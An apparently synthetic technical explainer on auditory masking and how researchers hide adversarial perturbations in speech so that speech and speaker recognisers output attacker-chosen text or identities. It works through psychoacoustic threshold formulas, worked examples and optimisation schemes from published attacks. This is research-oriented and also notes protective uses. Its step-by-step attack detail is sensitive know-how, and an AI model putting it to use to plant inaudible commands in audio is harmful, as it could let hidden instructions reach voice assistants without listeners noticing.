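# Auditory masking and the limits on hiding adversarial noise in speech

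## How hearing works and what hiding noise in speech means

Auditory masking is the effect by which one sound makes another harder, or impossible, to hear. A running tap hides the ticking of a kitchen clock, even though the clock is as loud as before. Audio engineers have used the effect for decades. MP3 encoders, for example, save space by storing sounds less precisely when louder ones will mask them. In the late 2010s, machine-learning security researchers began using masking to hide sounds in recorded speech that change how a computer interprets the recording.

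That sound is an adversarial perturbation, computed to change a model's output when added to a recording. The model may be a speech recogniser (often called ASR, for automatic speech recognition), which turns speech into text, or a speaker recogniser, which identifies who is speaking. If x is the original recording and δ is the perturbation, the model and the listener both receive x + δ. The perturbation should change the model's output without the listener noticing it.

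Most later work starts from the attack that Carlini and Wagner demonstrated in *Audio Adversarial Examples* (2018). They attacked Mozilla's version of DeepSpeech, a neural speech recogniser. The attack was white-box, meaning that it used the recogniser's own parameters and gradients. At each step, the program calculated how a small change to every sample of the recording would move the transcription towards a chosen sentence, then made that change. It repeated this up to 5,000 times. Carlini and Wagner aimed each of 100 recordings at ten wrong sentences picked at random, and in every case the recogniser's output matched the chosen sentence exactly.

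### Who adds the noise, and what counts as unnoticed

Adversarial noise in speech is usually described as a tool for attackers. In *DOMPTEUR*, Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues (2021) imagine a recording in which a person says "Play the Beatles" while the recogniser outputs a command to unlock the front door. Speakers can also add perturbations to their own recordings so that machines cannot transcribe, identify or clone their voices. This use, called voice protection, needs the same kind of computation. Carlini and Wagner did something close to this when they computed perturbations that made DeepSpeech output no text. This was easier than making it output a particular sentence, and the noise could be quieter.

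Both the attacker and the protective speaker want the noise to go unnoticed, but "unnoticed" can mean several things. In *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019) call a perturbation imperceptible if people cannot tell the perturbed audio x + δ from the original x. Their listening tests split this into separate tasks. In one, a listener hears a single clip and reports whether it contains any background noise. In another, the listener hears two clips and picks the more natural one. In the hardest, the listener hears two clips and reports whether they differ at all.

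Listeners may miss a perturbation in the single-clip task but notice it in the comparison, since a faint hiss that would pass for an ordinary recording fault becomes obvious next to a clean copy. The victim of an attack hears one clip, without the original. A speaker who protects a recording has both versions and will probably compare them before publishing, though the eventual audience hears only one. Qin and colleagues found that listeners reported noise in 19% of clean clips and heard a difference between two copies of the same file 15% of the time. A perturbation is therefore inaudible if listeners report noise or a difference no more often than they do with clean audio.

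Some claims use an even weaker sense of hiding. *Did you hear that?* (Alzantot, Balaji and Srivastava, 2018) reports that the added noise left 89% of listeners' perception of the clip unchanged. On that wording, a listener who heard a hiss but still recognized the same spoken word could count towards the 89%. The result is useful for understanding the attack, but it concerns whether listeners heard the same word and gives little evidence about whether they noticed the noise.

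### Speech as a grid of numbers

A digital recording is a list of samples, each a measurement of the sound wave at one instant. The sampling rate is the number of samples per second. Speech recognisers commonly use 16,000 samples per second (16 kHz), each stored as a 16-bit whole number between −32,768 and 32,767. A recording can only represent frequencies up to half its sampling rate, so a 16 kHz recording contains nothing above 8,000 Hz.

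Sound levels are given in decibels (dB), which express ratios. Ten times the amplitude is 20 dB more, twice the amplitude is about 6 dB more, and a negative number means that the sound is weaker than whatever it is compared with. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), the power of the speech divided by the power of the perturbation, is also given in dB. For sound in air, dB SPL (sound pressure level) gives the level relative to a standard pressure, close to that of the faintest 1,000 Hz tone a young adult can hear. Conversation reaches the listener at around 60 to 65 dB SPL. A sound file has no SPL by itself, because it fixes only the ratios between its parts and the SPL depends on the listener's volume setting.

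The samples show when a sound is loud but do not directly show which frequencies it contains. The Fourier transform computes the sound's spectrum, which is the distribution of its energy over frequency. Speech changes too quickly for one spectrum of a whole sentence to be of much use, so the short-time Fourier transform cuts the recording into short overlapping frames and computes a spectrum for each. The result is a grid of time-frequency bins, each covering one frequency in one frame.

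The frame length is a compromise, because longer frames separate frequencies more finely but blur timing. Szurley and Kolter (2019), in *Perceptual Based Adversarial Audio Attacks*, give 10 to 20 milliseconds (ms) as typical for speech, on the assumption that the sound stays roughly steady for that long. At 16 kHz, a 20 ms frame holds 320 samples and gives frequency bins 50 Hz apart. Qin and colleagues use frames of 2,048 samples, which last 128 ms and give bins about 8 Hz apart.

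On such a grid, the energy of speech is spread very unevenly. In the vowel in "father", the vocal folds open and close between a hundred and a few hundred times a second. This produces a fundamental frequency and harmonics at its multiples, some of which are strengthened by the resonances of the throat and mouth. Most of the vowel's energy lies below about 1,000 Hz, and little remains above 4,000 Hz. In an "s", the vocal folds are still, and air rushing past the teeth makes a hiss with no harmonics. The hiss is weaker overall than the vowel, and most of its energy lies above 4,000 Hz, with some beyond the 8,000 Hz limit of a recording sampled at 16 kHz. During a pause, the grid is almost empty.

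Eisenhofer and colleagues put the range of the human voice at approximately 300 to 5,000 Hz, and point out that recognisers trained on 16 kHz audio receive everything from 0 to 8,000 Hz. The voice range is rough, since it leaves out the fundamental frequency of most voices and much of every "s", but recognisers do receive frequencies where speech usually has little energy.

### What the ear fails to hear

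The threshold in quiet is the lowest level at which a listener hears a tone of a given frequency when there is no other sound. Moore explains in *Psychoacoustics* that the chance of detection rises gradually with level, so experimenters choose a point on that rise to define the threshold. In a typical procedure, the listener hears two intervals and chooses which one contains the tone. Guessing gives 50% correct, and the threshold is the level at which the listener reaches, for example, 75%.

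The threshold varies widely with frequency. It is lowest at around 3,000 to 4,000 Hz, partly because the ear canal and outer ear resonate there and boost the sound at the eardrum by up to about 15 dB. It rises steeply towards the bass. A 50 Hz tone is audible only above 40 dB SPL, while a 3,000 Hz tone is audible at about 0 dB SPL or slightly below. For most adults, the threshold also rises quickly above 15,000 Hz. For tones shorter than about 200 ms, each halving of duration raises the threshold by about 3 dB, so a 25 ms tone has to be about 9 dB stronger than a 200 ms tone to be heard.

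These thresholds are all averages over young listeners with normal hearing. Moore notes that a person's threshold at some frequency can be 20 dB above or below the average and still count as normal. Noise just under the average threshold will therefore be audible to a fair number of people.

The hearing threshold for a sound rises when another sound is present. The louder sound is called the masker and the sound it hides is the maskee. When both occur at once, this is simultaneous masking. How much a masker hides depends above all on how close the two sounds are in frequency. *The auditory filterbank* (Patterson, 1995) traces this idea to Harvey Fletcher's classic "band-widening" experiment, published in 1940. Fletcher placed a tone in the middle of a band of noise and measured how strong the tone had to be for a listener to detect it. He then widened the band while keeping the noise power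 per hertz constant. At first the extra noise made the tone harder to hear, but beyond a certain width, more noise made no difference. *Fletcher and the power spectrum model of hearing* (Carlyon, 1995) explains that only the noise components close to the tone's frequency had masked it.

The width at which the effect stops growing is the critical band, the frequency range within which the ear pools sound. Fletcher proposed that the inner ear behaves like a bank of overlapping filters, each passing a limited range of frequencies, and that a listener trying to detect a tone uses the filter centred near it. The tone becomes audible when it is strong enough relative to the noise passing through that filter. This is the power spectrum model of masking, and the hiding methods in this field use some form of it. The model is an approximation because it uses the masker's long-term average spectrum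 and leaves out moment-to-moment fluctuations, which are always present in speech.

Later experiments measured the filters more directly. In the notched-noise method, which Moore credits to Patterson, the tone sits in a gap between two bands of noise. As the experimenter widens the gap, less noise leaks into the filter around the tone and the threshold falls, and the rate at which it falls reveals the filter's shape. The filters have rounded tops and steep sides, and their width is typically 10 to 15% of the centre frequency. By the equation that Moore gives for a closely related measure of width, a filter centred on 250 Hz is about 52 Hz wide, one at 1,000 Hz about 132 Hz, and one at 5,000 Hz about 560 Hz. The ear thus resolves bass frequencies finely and treble coarsely. The Bark scale, due to Eberhard Zwicker and his co-workers, builds this into the frequency axis by counting in critical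 bands instead of hertz. (Moore's own scale does the same job with slightly different numbers.)

A masker also hides sounds outside its own frequency band, and its effect extends further above the band than below it. Egan and Hake, whose results Moore reproduces, used a narrow band of noise centred on 410 Hz as the masker and measured the threshold of a tone at many frequencies on either side. Noise suits this measurement better than a tone, because two tones close in frequency beat against each other, which makes the fainter one detectable. Masking patterns of this kind fall off very steeply below the masker's frequency, by 55 to 240 dB per octave (a halving of frequency). They fall off more gently above it, and more gently still as the masker gets louder. Raising the masker by 10 dB raised the tone's threshold by about 10 dB near 410 Hz, but by more than 10 dB between about 1,300 and 2,000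 Hz. This effect is called the upward spread of masking. In speech, the strong low harmonics of a loud vowel therefore hide some noise at frequencies well above them, and almost none below.

Masking also continues after the masker stops. In a forward-masking experiment, the listener hears a masker and then, after a short gap, a very brief probe tone whose threshold the experimenter measures. Jesteadt, Bacon and Lehman (1982) list such studies going back to the 1930s, including Lüscher and Zwislocki (1949) and Elliott (1962). The masking is strongest right after the masker stops and shrinks in proportion to the logarithm of the delay, so most of the decline comes early. According to Moore, it is gone after 100 to 200 ms, whatever its initial strength. Eisenhofer and colleagues give a looser figure of a few hundred milliseconds, but the shorter figure is safer for hiding noise.

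Forward masking also grows slowly with level. Raising the masker by 10 dB adds roughly 10 dB of simultaneous masking but may add only 3 dB of forward masking. A shouted vowel therefore hides noise in the pause after it only a little better than a vowel spoken at normal volume.

A masker can also hide a sound that comes just before it. This is called backward masking, and textbooks often give its duration as about 20 ms. Moore reports that the effect depends heavily on practice, and that practised listeners often show little or none. He adds that the larger effects in beginners may come from confusing the probe with the masker. Backward masking is therefore an unreliable way to hide noise from an attentive listener. Forward and backward masking together are called temporal masking.

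### Why a limit on sample values predicts audibility badly

The measure that early attacks used to keep their noise small does not account for any of this. Research on adversarial examples began with images, where the usual rule limits the largest change to any single pixel. Carlini and Wagner applied this rule to sound. They measured a perturbation by its largest sample, in decibels relative to the largest sample of the speech, and their program lowered the permitted maximum step by step until it could no longer find a perturbation that worked. The final perturbations averaged −31 dB, and 95% were between −15 and −45 dB. They acknowledged that the metric might not be perfect, but held that a small enough perturbation would be imperceptible.

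A cap of this kind is the same for every sample, whether it falls in the loudest vowel or in the gap between two words. Each time the program lowers the cap, it has to shrink the tallest peaks of the noise and make up for the lost effect elsewhere in the clip. Qin and colleagues describe the result as a small amount of noise added consistently throughout the recording.

Suppose a clip contains a vowel whose samples peak at 10,000, followed by a pause in which the recording's faint background peaks at 10. A perturbation at Carlini and Wagner's average of −31 dB peaks at about 282 in both the vowel and the pause, which is far below the vowel's peak but about 28 times the background's.

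| | Loud frame (vowel) | Silent frame (pause) |
|---|---|---|
| Peak of the recording | 10,000 | 10 |
| Peak of the added noise | 282 | 282 |
| Noise relative to the peak of the whole clip | −31 dB | −31 dB |
| Noise relative to the peak of its own frame | −31 dB | +29 dB |

If the listener sets the volume so that the vowel arrives at 65 dB SPL, and the waveforms have roughly similar shapes, the noise arrives at about 34 dB SPL in both frames. During the vowel, much of the noise has a fair chance of going unheard, at least at frequencies where the vowel is strong. During the pause, the recorded background is about 5 dB SPL and the threshold in quiet is close to zero over the middle frequencies, so a listener wearing headphones in a quiet place hears a hiss that starts to emerge as the word ends. Forward masking covers the beginning of the pause but fades, and backward masking covers the last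 few milliseconds at best. If the pause lasts half a second, the speech provides no masking for more than half of it. Even a perturbation at −45 dB, the quiet end of the range, would peak at 56 and be 15 dB above the background during the pause.

Carlini and Wagner compare their −31 dB to the difference between a person talking and the ambient noise of a quiet room. The comparison is fair and shows the problem. Listeners don't notice the noise of a quiet room while someone is speaking, but they can often hear it when the speaker stops.

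The two frames also show that Carlini and Wagner's measure can rank perturbations in the wrong order. Suppose all the noise energy in the pause is moved into the vowel frame. If the frames are equally long, the total noise energy has not changed, and the SNR over the two frames stays at about 28 dB. The largest noise sample rises by about 3 dB, so the new perturbation is worse by their measure. It is very likely better for a listener because the pause is clean again, although the vowel must now mask noise 28 dB below it instead of 31 dB.

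Ignoring frequency causes a separate error. A 50 Hz tone and a 3,000 Hz tone that both peak at 282 count as equally large, but when each is played alone at 34 dB SPL, the 50 Hz tone is below the threshold in quiet and the 3,000 Hz tone is easy to hear. Alzantot and colleagues changed only the least significant bits of the samples, which is a similar limit with the same weakness. Changing the eight lowest bits of a 16-bit sample, for example, can move it by up to 255, nearly the noise level in the table.

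The cap works tolerably for images because, as Xu, Zhu and Yang (2022) observe in *Disappeared Command*, tiny changes spread over a picture are almost invisible and add no meaning to it. They contrast this with a perturbation that forces a new sentence on a speech recogniser, which has to carry something of that sentence and stays noticeable even when it is numerically small. In some of the attacks they review, people could make out the words of the hidden command. The ear's wide range probably also contributes to the difference between images and speech. Moore puts the span between the faintest audible sound and the loudest that does no damage at about 120 dB, a ratio of a million to one in amplitude. A change that is negligible beside the peaks of a recording can therefore still be far above the threshold of hearing when the recording falls silent.

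Stronger adversarial noise can get a better predicted quality rating than weaker noise if the speech masks more of it. Szurley and Kolter made DeepSpeech transcribe 100 randomly chosen recordings as "open the door", once limiting only the total energy of the perturbation and once also penalizing noise where the speech would not mask it. Both versions succeeded on every recording. The masking-aware noise had about 2.4 times the power (an SNR of 24.1 dB against 27.9 dB), but its recordings scored higher on PESQ, a standard algorithm that predicts how listeners would rate speech quality (4.0 against 3.3, with a maximum of 4.5). PESQ only estimates listeners' ratings, and the energy limit in this experiment is gentler than a cap on individual samples because it lets the noise gather in one place.

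## Computing the masking threshold of a speech signal

The masking threshold gives a level for every time-frequency bin of a recording. An added sound that stays below that level in every bin should be inaudible, as far as the underlying model of hearing is right. The researchers who first hid adversarial perturbations this way took the calculation from audio compression, where the threshold limits the error an encoder may introduce at each frequency, and applied that limit to the perturbation instead.

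The calculation is based on psychoacoustic model 1 of the MPEG-1 audio standard. According to O'Reilly's *Example Codec Perceptual Model*, the standard recommends model 1 for layers I and II and a different model for layer III, which is MP3, although some papers call model 1 the MP3 model. Lin and Abdulla (2015), in *Audio Watermark*, used model 1 to hide copyright marks in audio files because it took less computing time than model 2 for the same minimum threshold. Qin and colleagues simplified Lin and Abdulla's version for an attack on a speech recogniser, and the formulas below come from the appendix to Qin and colleagues' paper.

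The threshold depends only on the original recording, so a program can compute it once, before creating the perturbation, and reuse it for any target. Wang, Guo and Xie (2020) followed the same steps in *Inaudible Adversarial Perturbations for Targeted Attack in Speaker Recognition* to make a speaker recogniser name the wrong person.

### From samples to decibels

The first step is the short-time Fourier transform. Qin and colleagues use frames of 2,048 samples that start 512 samples apart, or 32 ms at 16 kHz, so each moment of the recording falls into four frames. A Hann window fades each frame in and out, which reduces the false frequencies created by cutting up the recording.

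If s(k) is the Fourier coefficient in bin k and N is the frame length, the level of the bin in decibels is

P(k) = 10 log₁₀ |s(k) / N|²

These decibels have no fixed relation to what a listener hears. The next step assigns them one, by shifting all levels in the frame until the loudest bin stands at 96 dB:

L(k) = 96 − max P + P(k)

From here on, the calculation treats L(k) as if it were dB SPL. (The figure of 96 dB matches the range of 16-bit audio, since 20 log₁₀ 65,536 is about 96.)

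The perturbation needs the same shift before it can be compared with the threshold. Its level in bin k is 96 − max P + Pδ(k), where Pδ(k) is computed from the perturbation and max P from the speech. If the formula used the perturbation's own maximum, every perturbation would peak at 96 dB, however faint it was.

### Finding the maskers

A spectrum of 2,048 samples has 1,025 bins from 0 to 8,000 Hz. A bin counts as a masker only if it is at least as strong as the bins on either side, reaches the threshold in quiet, and is the strongest candidate within 0.5 Bark.

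The second test needs a formula for the threshold in quiet. For a frequency f in hertz, it is

Tq(f) = 3.64 (f/1000)^(−0.8) − 6.5 exp(−0.6 (f/1000 − 3.3)²) + 0.001 (f/1000)⁴

The first term raises the threshold at low frequencies, the second lowers it around 3,300 Hz, and the third raises it steeply at the top of the hearing range. At 1,000 Hz the formula gives a threshold of 3.4 dB.

The third test needs the Bark scale, which divides the range up to about 16,000 Hz into 24 critical bands. The formula is

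z(f) = 13 arctan(0.76 f/1000) + 3.5 arctan((f/7500)²)

In the formula as Qin and colleagues print it, the square could apply either to the ratio f/7500 or to the whole arctangent. The usual form, used here, squares the ratio. The choice makes almost no difference at 1,000 Hz, but it changes the value at 8,000 Hz by about 0.6 Bark, so it is worth checking which form an implementation uses.

In a vowel, the maskers are mostly harmonics. Suppose a low voice has harmonics 100 Hz apart. At 1,000 Hz, half a Bark is about 80 Hz, so neighbouring harmonics are more than half a Bark apart and each can count as a masker. Above about 1,350 Hz, half a Bark is wider than 100 Hz, and a weak harmonic next to a stronger one no longer counts.

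Each surviving masker then absorbs the power of its two neighbouring bins:

M = 10 log₁₀ (10^(L(k−1)/10) + 10^(L(k)/10) + 10^(L(k+1)/10))

Adding the power of the two neighbouring bins to the masker's corrects for the window, which spreads a steady tone over several bins. A tone at the exact centre of a bin appears in both neighbours at half its amplitude, so the correction raises the masker's level by 1.8 dB.

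### Spreading each masker over frequency

The program now computes how much each masker hides at every other frequency. Let zₘ be the masker's position on the Bark scale, and let Δz be the position of the maskee minus zₘ. Δz is then negative for sounds below the masker in frequency and positive for sounds above it. The threshold due to this one masker is

T = M − (6.025 + 0.275 zₘ) + S

The part in brackets is the drop at the masker's own frequency. Even there, a sound has to be 6 to 12 dB weaker than the masker to go unheard, depending on the frequency. S is the spreading function, which takes off more decibels the further the maskee lies from the masker:

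S = 27 Δz, if Δz is zero or negative

S = (−27 + 0.37 max(M − 40, 0)) Δz, if Δz is positive

Below the masker's frequency, masking falls by 27 dB per Bark, whatever the masker's level. Above it, the slope is the same for maskers of up to 40 dB, then flattens by 3.7 dB per Bark for every further 10 dB. This flattening represents the upward spread of masking. Other spreading functions exist, and Lin and Abdulla compare four of them. Qin and colleagues chose this one because it is simple.

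The last step combines the contributions of all the maskers, T₁, T₂ and so on, with the threshold in quiet:

θ(k) = 10 log₁₀ (10^(Tq/10) + 10^(T₁/10) + 10^(T₂/10) + …)

Here θ(k) is the masking threshold in bin k. The formula converts the decibels into powers and adds those, as the MPEG model does. Two contributions of 40 dB therefore give 43 dB, and a contribution 10 dB weaker than another adds only 0.4 dB to it. In most bins, one or two nearby maskers determine the threshold. Qin and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both describe masking as additive in the logarithmic domain, which is misleading because the formula adds powers, not decibels.

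### A 70 dB masker at 1,000 Hz

Suppose a frame contains a single masker at 1,000 Hz with a level M of 70 dB. Its position is 8.51 Bark, so the threshold at its own frequency is 6.025 + 0.275 × 8.51 = 8.4 dB below M, or 61.6 dB. The lower slope is 27 dB per Bark. The masker's level is 30 dB above 40 dB, so the upper slope is 27 − 0.37 × 30 = 15.9 dB per Bark.

| | 800 Hz | 1,000 Hz | 1,200 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|
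| Position (Bark) | 7.14 | 8.51 | 9.70 |
| Distance from the masker (Bark) | −1.37 | 0 | +1.19 |
| Loss through spreading (dB) | 37.0 | 0 | 18.9 |
| Masking threshold (dB) | 24.7 | 61.6 | 42.7 |

The threshold in quiet is about 4 dB at 800 Hz and 3 dB at 1,200 Hz, so adding it changes these results by less than 0.1 dB.

A perturbation can be 18 dB stronger at 1,200 Hz than at 800 Hz and stay masked, although both frequencies are 200 Hz from the 1,000 Hz masker. About 5 dB of this difference comes from the Bark scale, on which 1,200 Hz is slightly closer to 1,000 Hz than 800 Hz is. The other 13 dB arises because the masking threshold falls more gently above the masker than below it.

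The formulas agree reasonably well with the measurements that Moore reports. A slope of 27 dB per Bark amounts to about 102 dB over the octave below 1,000 Hz, which is within the measured range. If the masker rises from 70 to 80 dB, the threshold at 800 Hz rises by exactly 10 dB, but the threshold at 1,200 Hz rises by more than 14 dB, from 42.7 to 57.1 dB. This is consistent with the upward spread of masking in listeners.

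### Tonal and noise-like maskers

A hiss hides other sounds better than a pure tone of the same level does. The original MPEG model therefore sorts maskers into two kinds. As Szurley and Kolter describe it, tonal maskers are exact peaks in the spectrum, while each noise-like masker combines a group of frequencies and is placed at their geometric mean. The model then thins out both kinds with a sliding window before spreading them over frequency.

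Qin and colleagues treat every masker as tonal. This underestimates what noise-like maskers can hide, so any error should leave the perturbation quieter than necessary. It mainly affects hissing sounds such as "s" and "f". For noise-like maskers, the MPEG standard uses a drop of 2.025 + 0.175 zₘ instead of the 6.025 + 0.275 zₘ used for tonal ones. At 1,000 Hz that is 3.5 dB instead of 8.4 dB, so the perturbation could be almost 5 dB stronger there. The difference grows with frequency and reaches about 6 dB at 8,000 Hz.

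Ettenhofer, Schulze and Pizzi (2023), in *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples*, restored the distinction between tonal and non-tonal maskers. They expected the more detailed model to make perturbations harder to hear. Their experiments can't show how much the distinction contributes, because they compared their method with an attack that uses no masking, not with one that treats every masker as tonal.

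### Masking between frames

The calculation so far gives each frame its own threshold and ignores how a loud vowel can mask sounds in the frames after it. In *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?*, Schwarzer, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) added this effect, called temporal masking. Their perturbations caused neural networks that remove background noise from speech to output gibberish.

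Schwarzer and colleagues first compute the ordinary threshold for every frame. Each threshold also carries over to the same frequency bin in later frames, decaying exponentially at 0.02 per millisecond for up to 100 ms. For masking backwards in time, the decay is 0.16 per millisecond and the limit is 20 ms. Each bin then has several candidate thresholds, one from its own frame and others from the surrounding frames. They keep the highest instead of adding the powers, because in their trials this worked best for keeping the noise inaudible. They based the decay rates partly on Lin and Abdulla's book and partly on their own experiments.

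A forward decay of 0.02 per millisecond leaves 37% of the starting value after 50 ms. Their description does not specify whether this means 37% of the decibels or of the power. A threshold of 60 dB would fall to 22 dB if the decay applies to decibels, but only to 56 dB if it applies to power. Decay in decibels is closer to how forward masking fades in listeners.

The forward limit of 100 ms is at the cautious end of the measured range. The backward limit is harder to defend because backward masking is unreliable. It also has an effect only if frames are close together. In Qin and colleagues' set-up, frames start 32 ms apart, so a limit of 20 ms would not reach the neighbouring frame.

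### What the calculation assumes

Computing the masking threshold requires a guess about how loudly somebody will play the recording, because the threshold in quiet is an absolute level and the slope of the spreading function depends on one. O'Reilly's *Absolute Threshold of Hearing* makes the same point about audio compression, where designers cannot know the playback level in advance. Szurley and Kolter call the normalised level only an approximation, because actual levels also depend on the room and the microphone. Schwarzer and colleagues convert the samples to dB SPL explicitly instead of setting the loudest bin to 96 dB, but their conversion still assumes a volume setting.

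Turning up the volume raises both the speech and the noise, but not the listener's threshold in quiet. Suppose a designer assumes the loudest bin will reach the listener at 65 dB SPL and fills a pause with noise just below the threshold in quiet. If the listener turns the volume up by 20 dB, that noise will be almost 20 dB above the threshold. Assuming a level of 96 dB SPL is much safer in this respect, because someone who normally hears the loudest bin at 65 dB SPL would have to turn the volume up by about 31 dB before the noise rose above the threshold.

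Although assuming a high level is cautious in silence, it overestimates masking at frequencies above strong speech components when the recording is played more quietly, because loud maskers spread further upwards than soft ones. At 96 dB, the masker at 1,000 Hz has an upper slope of only 6.3 dB per Bark, and its threshold at 1,200 Hz is 15.8 dB below the masker. If the listener hears the masker at 70 dB SPL, a perturbation set at that threshold is heard at 54.2 dB SPL. The model's formulas give a threshold of 42.7 dB for a 70 dB masker, so the noise is 11.5 dB too strong.

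The threshold also depends on whether the program takes the maximum within each frame or over the whole clip. The printed formula takes it within each frame, which raises the peak of a pause's faint background to 96 dB, the same level as a vowel's. The threshold in quiet is then so far below the background that it has almost no effect, and the background has to mask the noise. If the program takes the maximum over the whole clip, a background 60 dB weaker than the vowel reaches only 36 dB, and the threshold in quiet sets the limit in many of the pause's bins.

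The formula for the threshold in quiet represents a young listener with acute hearing, which is a cautious choice for most audiences. Older listeners usually have higher thresholds, especially at high frequencies, and will miss noise that the formula counts as audible. Some people hear better than the curve at particular frequencies, because normal thresholds vary widely between people. Listening with two ears instead of one also lowers the threshold by about 2 dB. The calculation also uses the same spreading function slopes for every listener, so it can't be used to estimate what share of listeners would notice a perturbation.

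The calculation treats the sound within a frame as steady, giving each frame one threshold curve however much the sound changes. The MPEG model that O'Reilly describes starts from 256 frequency bins at a sampling rate of 44.1 kHz, which corresponds to a frame of about 12 ms. Qin and colleagues use 128 ms frames, which are long enough to contain a consonant and part of the following vowel.

If the first half of such a frame is silent and a loud vowel fills the second half, the vowel raises the threshold for the entire frame. Noise allowed by the raised threshold can then extend into the silence before the vowel, a fault that audio engineers call pre-echo. Overlapping frames limit this problem, because an earlier frame that ends just before the vowel contains only silence and so has a low threshold. But the Hann window reduces the last 20 ms of that earlier frame to less than a quarter of its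 original amplitude, so noise just before the vowel adds little to that frame's spectrum.

Shorter frames reduce the fault, but a 12 ms frame has bins about 83 Hz apart, which is too coarse to separate harmonics 100 Hz apart reliably. Some audio encoders switch between long frames for steady passages and short ones for sudden changes. The threshold calculations described here use a single frame length.

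Adding the maskers' effects as powers treats each masker as if the others were absent. Listening experiments with a masker on either side of a tone have found more masking than this sum predicts, so the threshold is too strict in such cases. It can also be too lenient because it ignores fluctuations in the maskers, and a listener may hear the noise when a masker briefly weakens.

The calculation also ignores the fact that the ear adds up the perturbation's power across each critical band. The thresholds behind the formulas come largely from experiments in which listeners tried to detect a single tone. O'Reilly gives this as a reason for caution even in audio compression, where the error is a complex noise. At 1,000 Hz, a critical band covers about 20 of Qin and colleagues' bins. If the perturbation is exactly at the threshold in all of them, every bin passes the test, but their combined power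 is about 11 dB above that of a single tone at the threshold, even after allowing for the overlap between neighbouring bins.

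## Keeping a perturbation below the threshold

A program that has computed the masking threshold of a recording still has to find a perturbation that fits under it and changes the model's output. If x is the recording, δ the perturbation, f the model and y the output that the attacker or protective speaker wants, the task is to

minimise ℓ(f(x + δ), y) while Lδ(t, k) ≤ θ(t, k) in every frame t and every bin k

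The loss ℓ is a number that falls as the model's output gets closer to y. Lδ is the perturbation's level in decibels, on the same scale as the threshold θ. (If the aim is only to spoil the output, y is the correct output and the program makes the loss as large as it can.)

A ten-second recording at 16 kHz has 160,000 samples. On the grid that Qin and colleagues use, it has about 309 frames of 1,025 bins each, so the perturbation must stay within more than 300,000 limits at once. Changing the samples in the direction given by the gradient of the loss usually pushes the noise over the threshold in at least one bin. For some recordings and targets, there may be no perturbation that stays within every limit and still works. In those cases, either the noise exceeds some of the limits or the attack fails, and the choice of method largely determines which.

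### Scaling the gradient

In *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018) made the changes smaller wherever the noise was close to the threshold. They attacked Kaldi, an open-source speech recognition toolkit, configured so that a neural network estimates the speech sounds in each frame and a separate search turns those estimates into words.

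The attack starts by deciding when each sound of the target sentence should occur. People can say a sentence at many speeds, so the program picks the timing that best fits the recording it is about to change. It then adjusts the recording step by step. At each step it computes the room left under the threshold in every bin,

Φ(t, k) = θ(t, k) − Lδ(t, k)

and sets negative values to zero. It rescales the results so that the bin with the most room gets a weight of 1 and the bin with the least gets 0, and multiplies the gradient in each bin by its weight. If one bin has 40 dB of room, another has 10 dB and a third is already 5 dB over, the weights are 1, 0.25 and 0. A second weight, which depends only on the threshold, further reduces the changes in bins where the threshold is low.

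The thresholds left little room for noise, so Schönherr and colleagues added an allowance of λ decibels to every bin. With λ = 20, a bin whose noise is 15 dB over the threshold is still treated as having 5 dB of room.

This weighting slows the noise's growth near the threshold but does not guarantee that it stays below. One large step can cross the limit, and a change in one bin also affects neighbouring bins. A weight of zero stops the program from either adding noise to a bin or removing it. Schönherr and colleagues averaged the excess over the threshold across all bins, counting bins below it as zero. (Their printed formula has the opposite sign, but the accompanying text makes the meaning clear.) After 500 steps on speech, the average excess was 10.1 dB without any thresholds, 5.5 dB with λ = 20 and 3.1 dB with λ = 0. In the slides of a 2019 talk with the same title, Schönherr, Kohls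 and colleagues claim only that the noise can stay mostly within the hearing thresholds.

A smaller allowance also made the attack less reliable. The word error rate counts wrong, missing and extra words as a percentage of the words in the target sentence, so it can exceed 100% when the recogniser outputs many extra words. After 500 steps, it was 2% without thresholds, 11% with λ = 40 and 138% with λ = 0. With λ = 20, choosing the timing well cut the word error rate from 64% to 36% and the average excess from 7.0 to 5.5 dB.

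The success rate of up to 98% comes from a longer test. Schönherr and colleagues randomly paired 100 recordings with target sentences and let the program run for up to 5,000 steps, stopping as soon as the transcription was exactly right. It failed on two of the 100 speech recordings with λ = 40, and on nine of 100 music recordings with λ = 0. Successful recordings were noisier at the strictest setting, λ = 0 (an SNR of 19.4 dB), than at λ = 20 (21.8 dB), because the stricter setting needs more steps and each step can add noise. Recognisers have changed a great deal since 2018, so the success rates are now of historical interest.

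### Penalising noise above the threshold

Qin and colleagues put the limit into the loss itself. Their program minimises

ℓ(f(x + δ), y) + α × (average over all bins k of max(Lδ(k) − θ(k), 0))

The second term is a hinge loss, which is zero for a bin below its threshold and rises linearly above it. A bin 6 dB over adds 6 to the sum before averaging. The weight α sets the size of the penalty for an excess relative to the penalty for a wrong transcription.

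In an average of this kind, one bin that is 20 dB over the threshold counts as much as 20 bins that are each 1 dB over, although a listener is more likely to notice the single strong component.

Logarithms made the optimisation unstable, so Qin and colleagues removed them from the version that the program runs, which compares powers instead of decibels. This makes the penalty weakest where the speech is weak. Suppose the threshold is 60 dB in one bin of a frame and 20 dB in another. Noise 3 dB over the threshold in the first bin adds about 1,000,000 units to the penalty. Noise 20 dB over the threshold in the second adds 9,900, about a hundredth as much, although it is probably far easier to hear.

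The optimisation runs in two stages. The first ignores masking and, like Carlini and Wagner's attack, caps the perturbation's largest sample. The cap starts at 2,000 on the 16-bit scale, and the program lowers it by at least a fifth whenever a check finds that the attack works. After 1,000 steps, this gives a fairly small perturbation that produces the target sentence. The second stage removes the cap, adds the penalty and continues for 4,000 steps. The penalty's weight, α, starts at 0.05. Every 20 steps, the program raises it by a fifth if the attack is working, and every 50 steps, it lowers it by a fifth if the attack is failing. The longer interval gives a failing attack time to recover.

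Qin and colleagues found it hard to minimise the penalty directly without first capping the size of the perturbation at each sample. Their explanation is that a very large perturbation is too far above the threshold for the program to reduce it while keeping the recogniser on the target sentence. A small one starts much closer to the threshold. The cap is a poor measure of audibility, but it helps to find a starting point.

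Qin and colleagues attacked Lingvo, a neural speech recogniser from Google. They took 1,000 recordings from LibriSpeech, a collection of English audiobook readings, and perturbed each one to make Lingvo transcribe it as a different sentence of about the same length. Lingvo transcribed all 1,000 perturbed recordings exactly as intended, but only 58.6% of the original recordings without an error.

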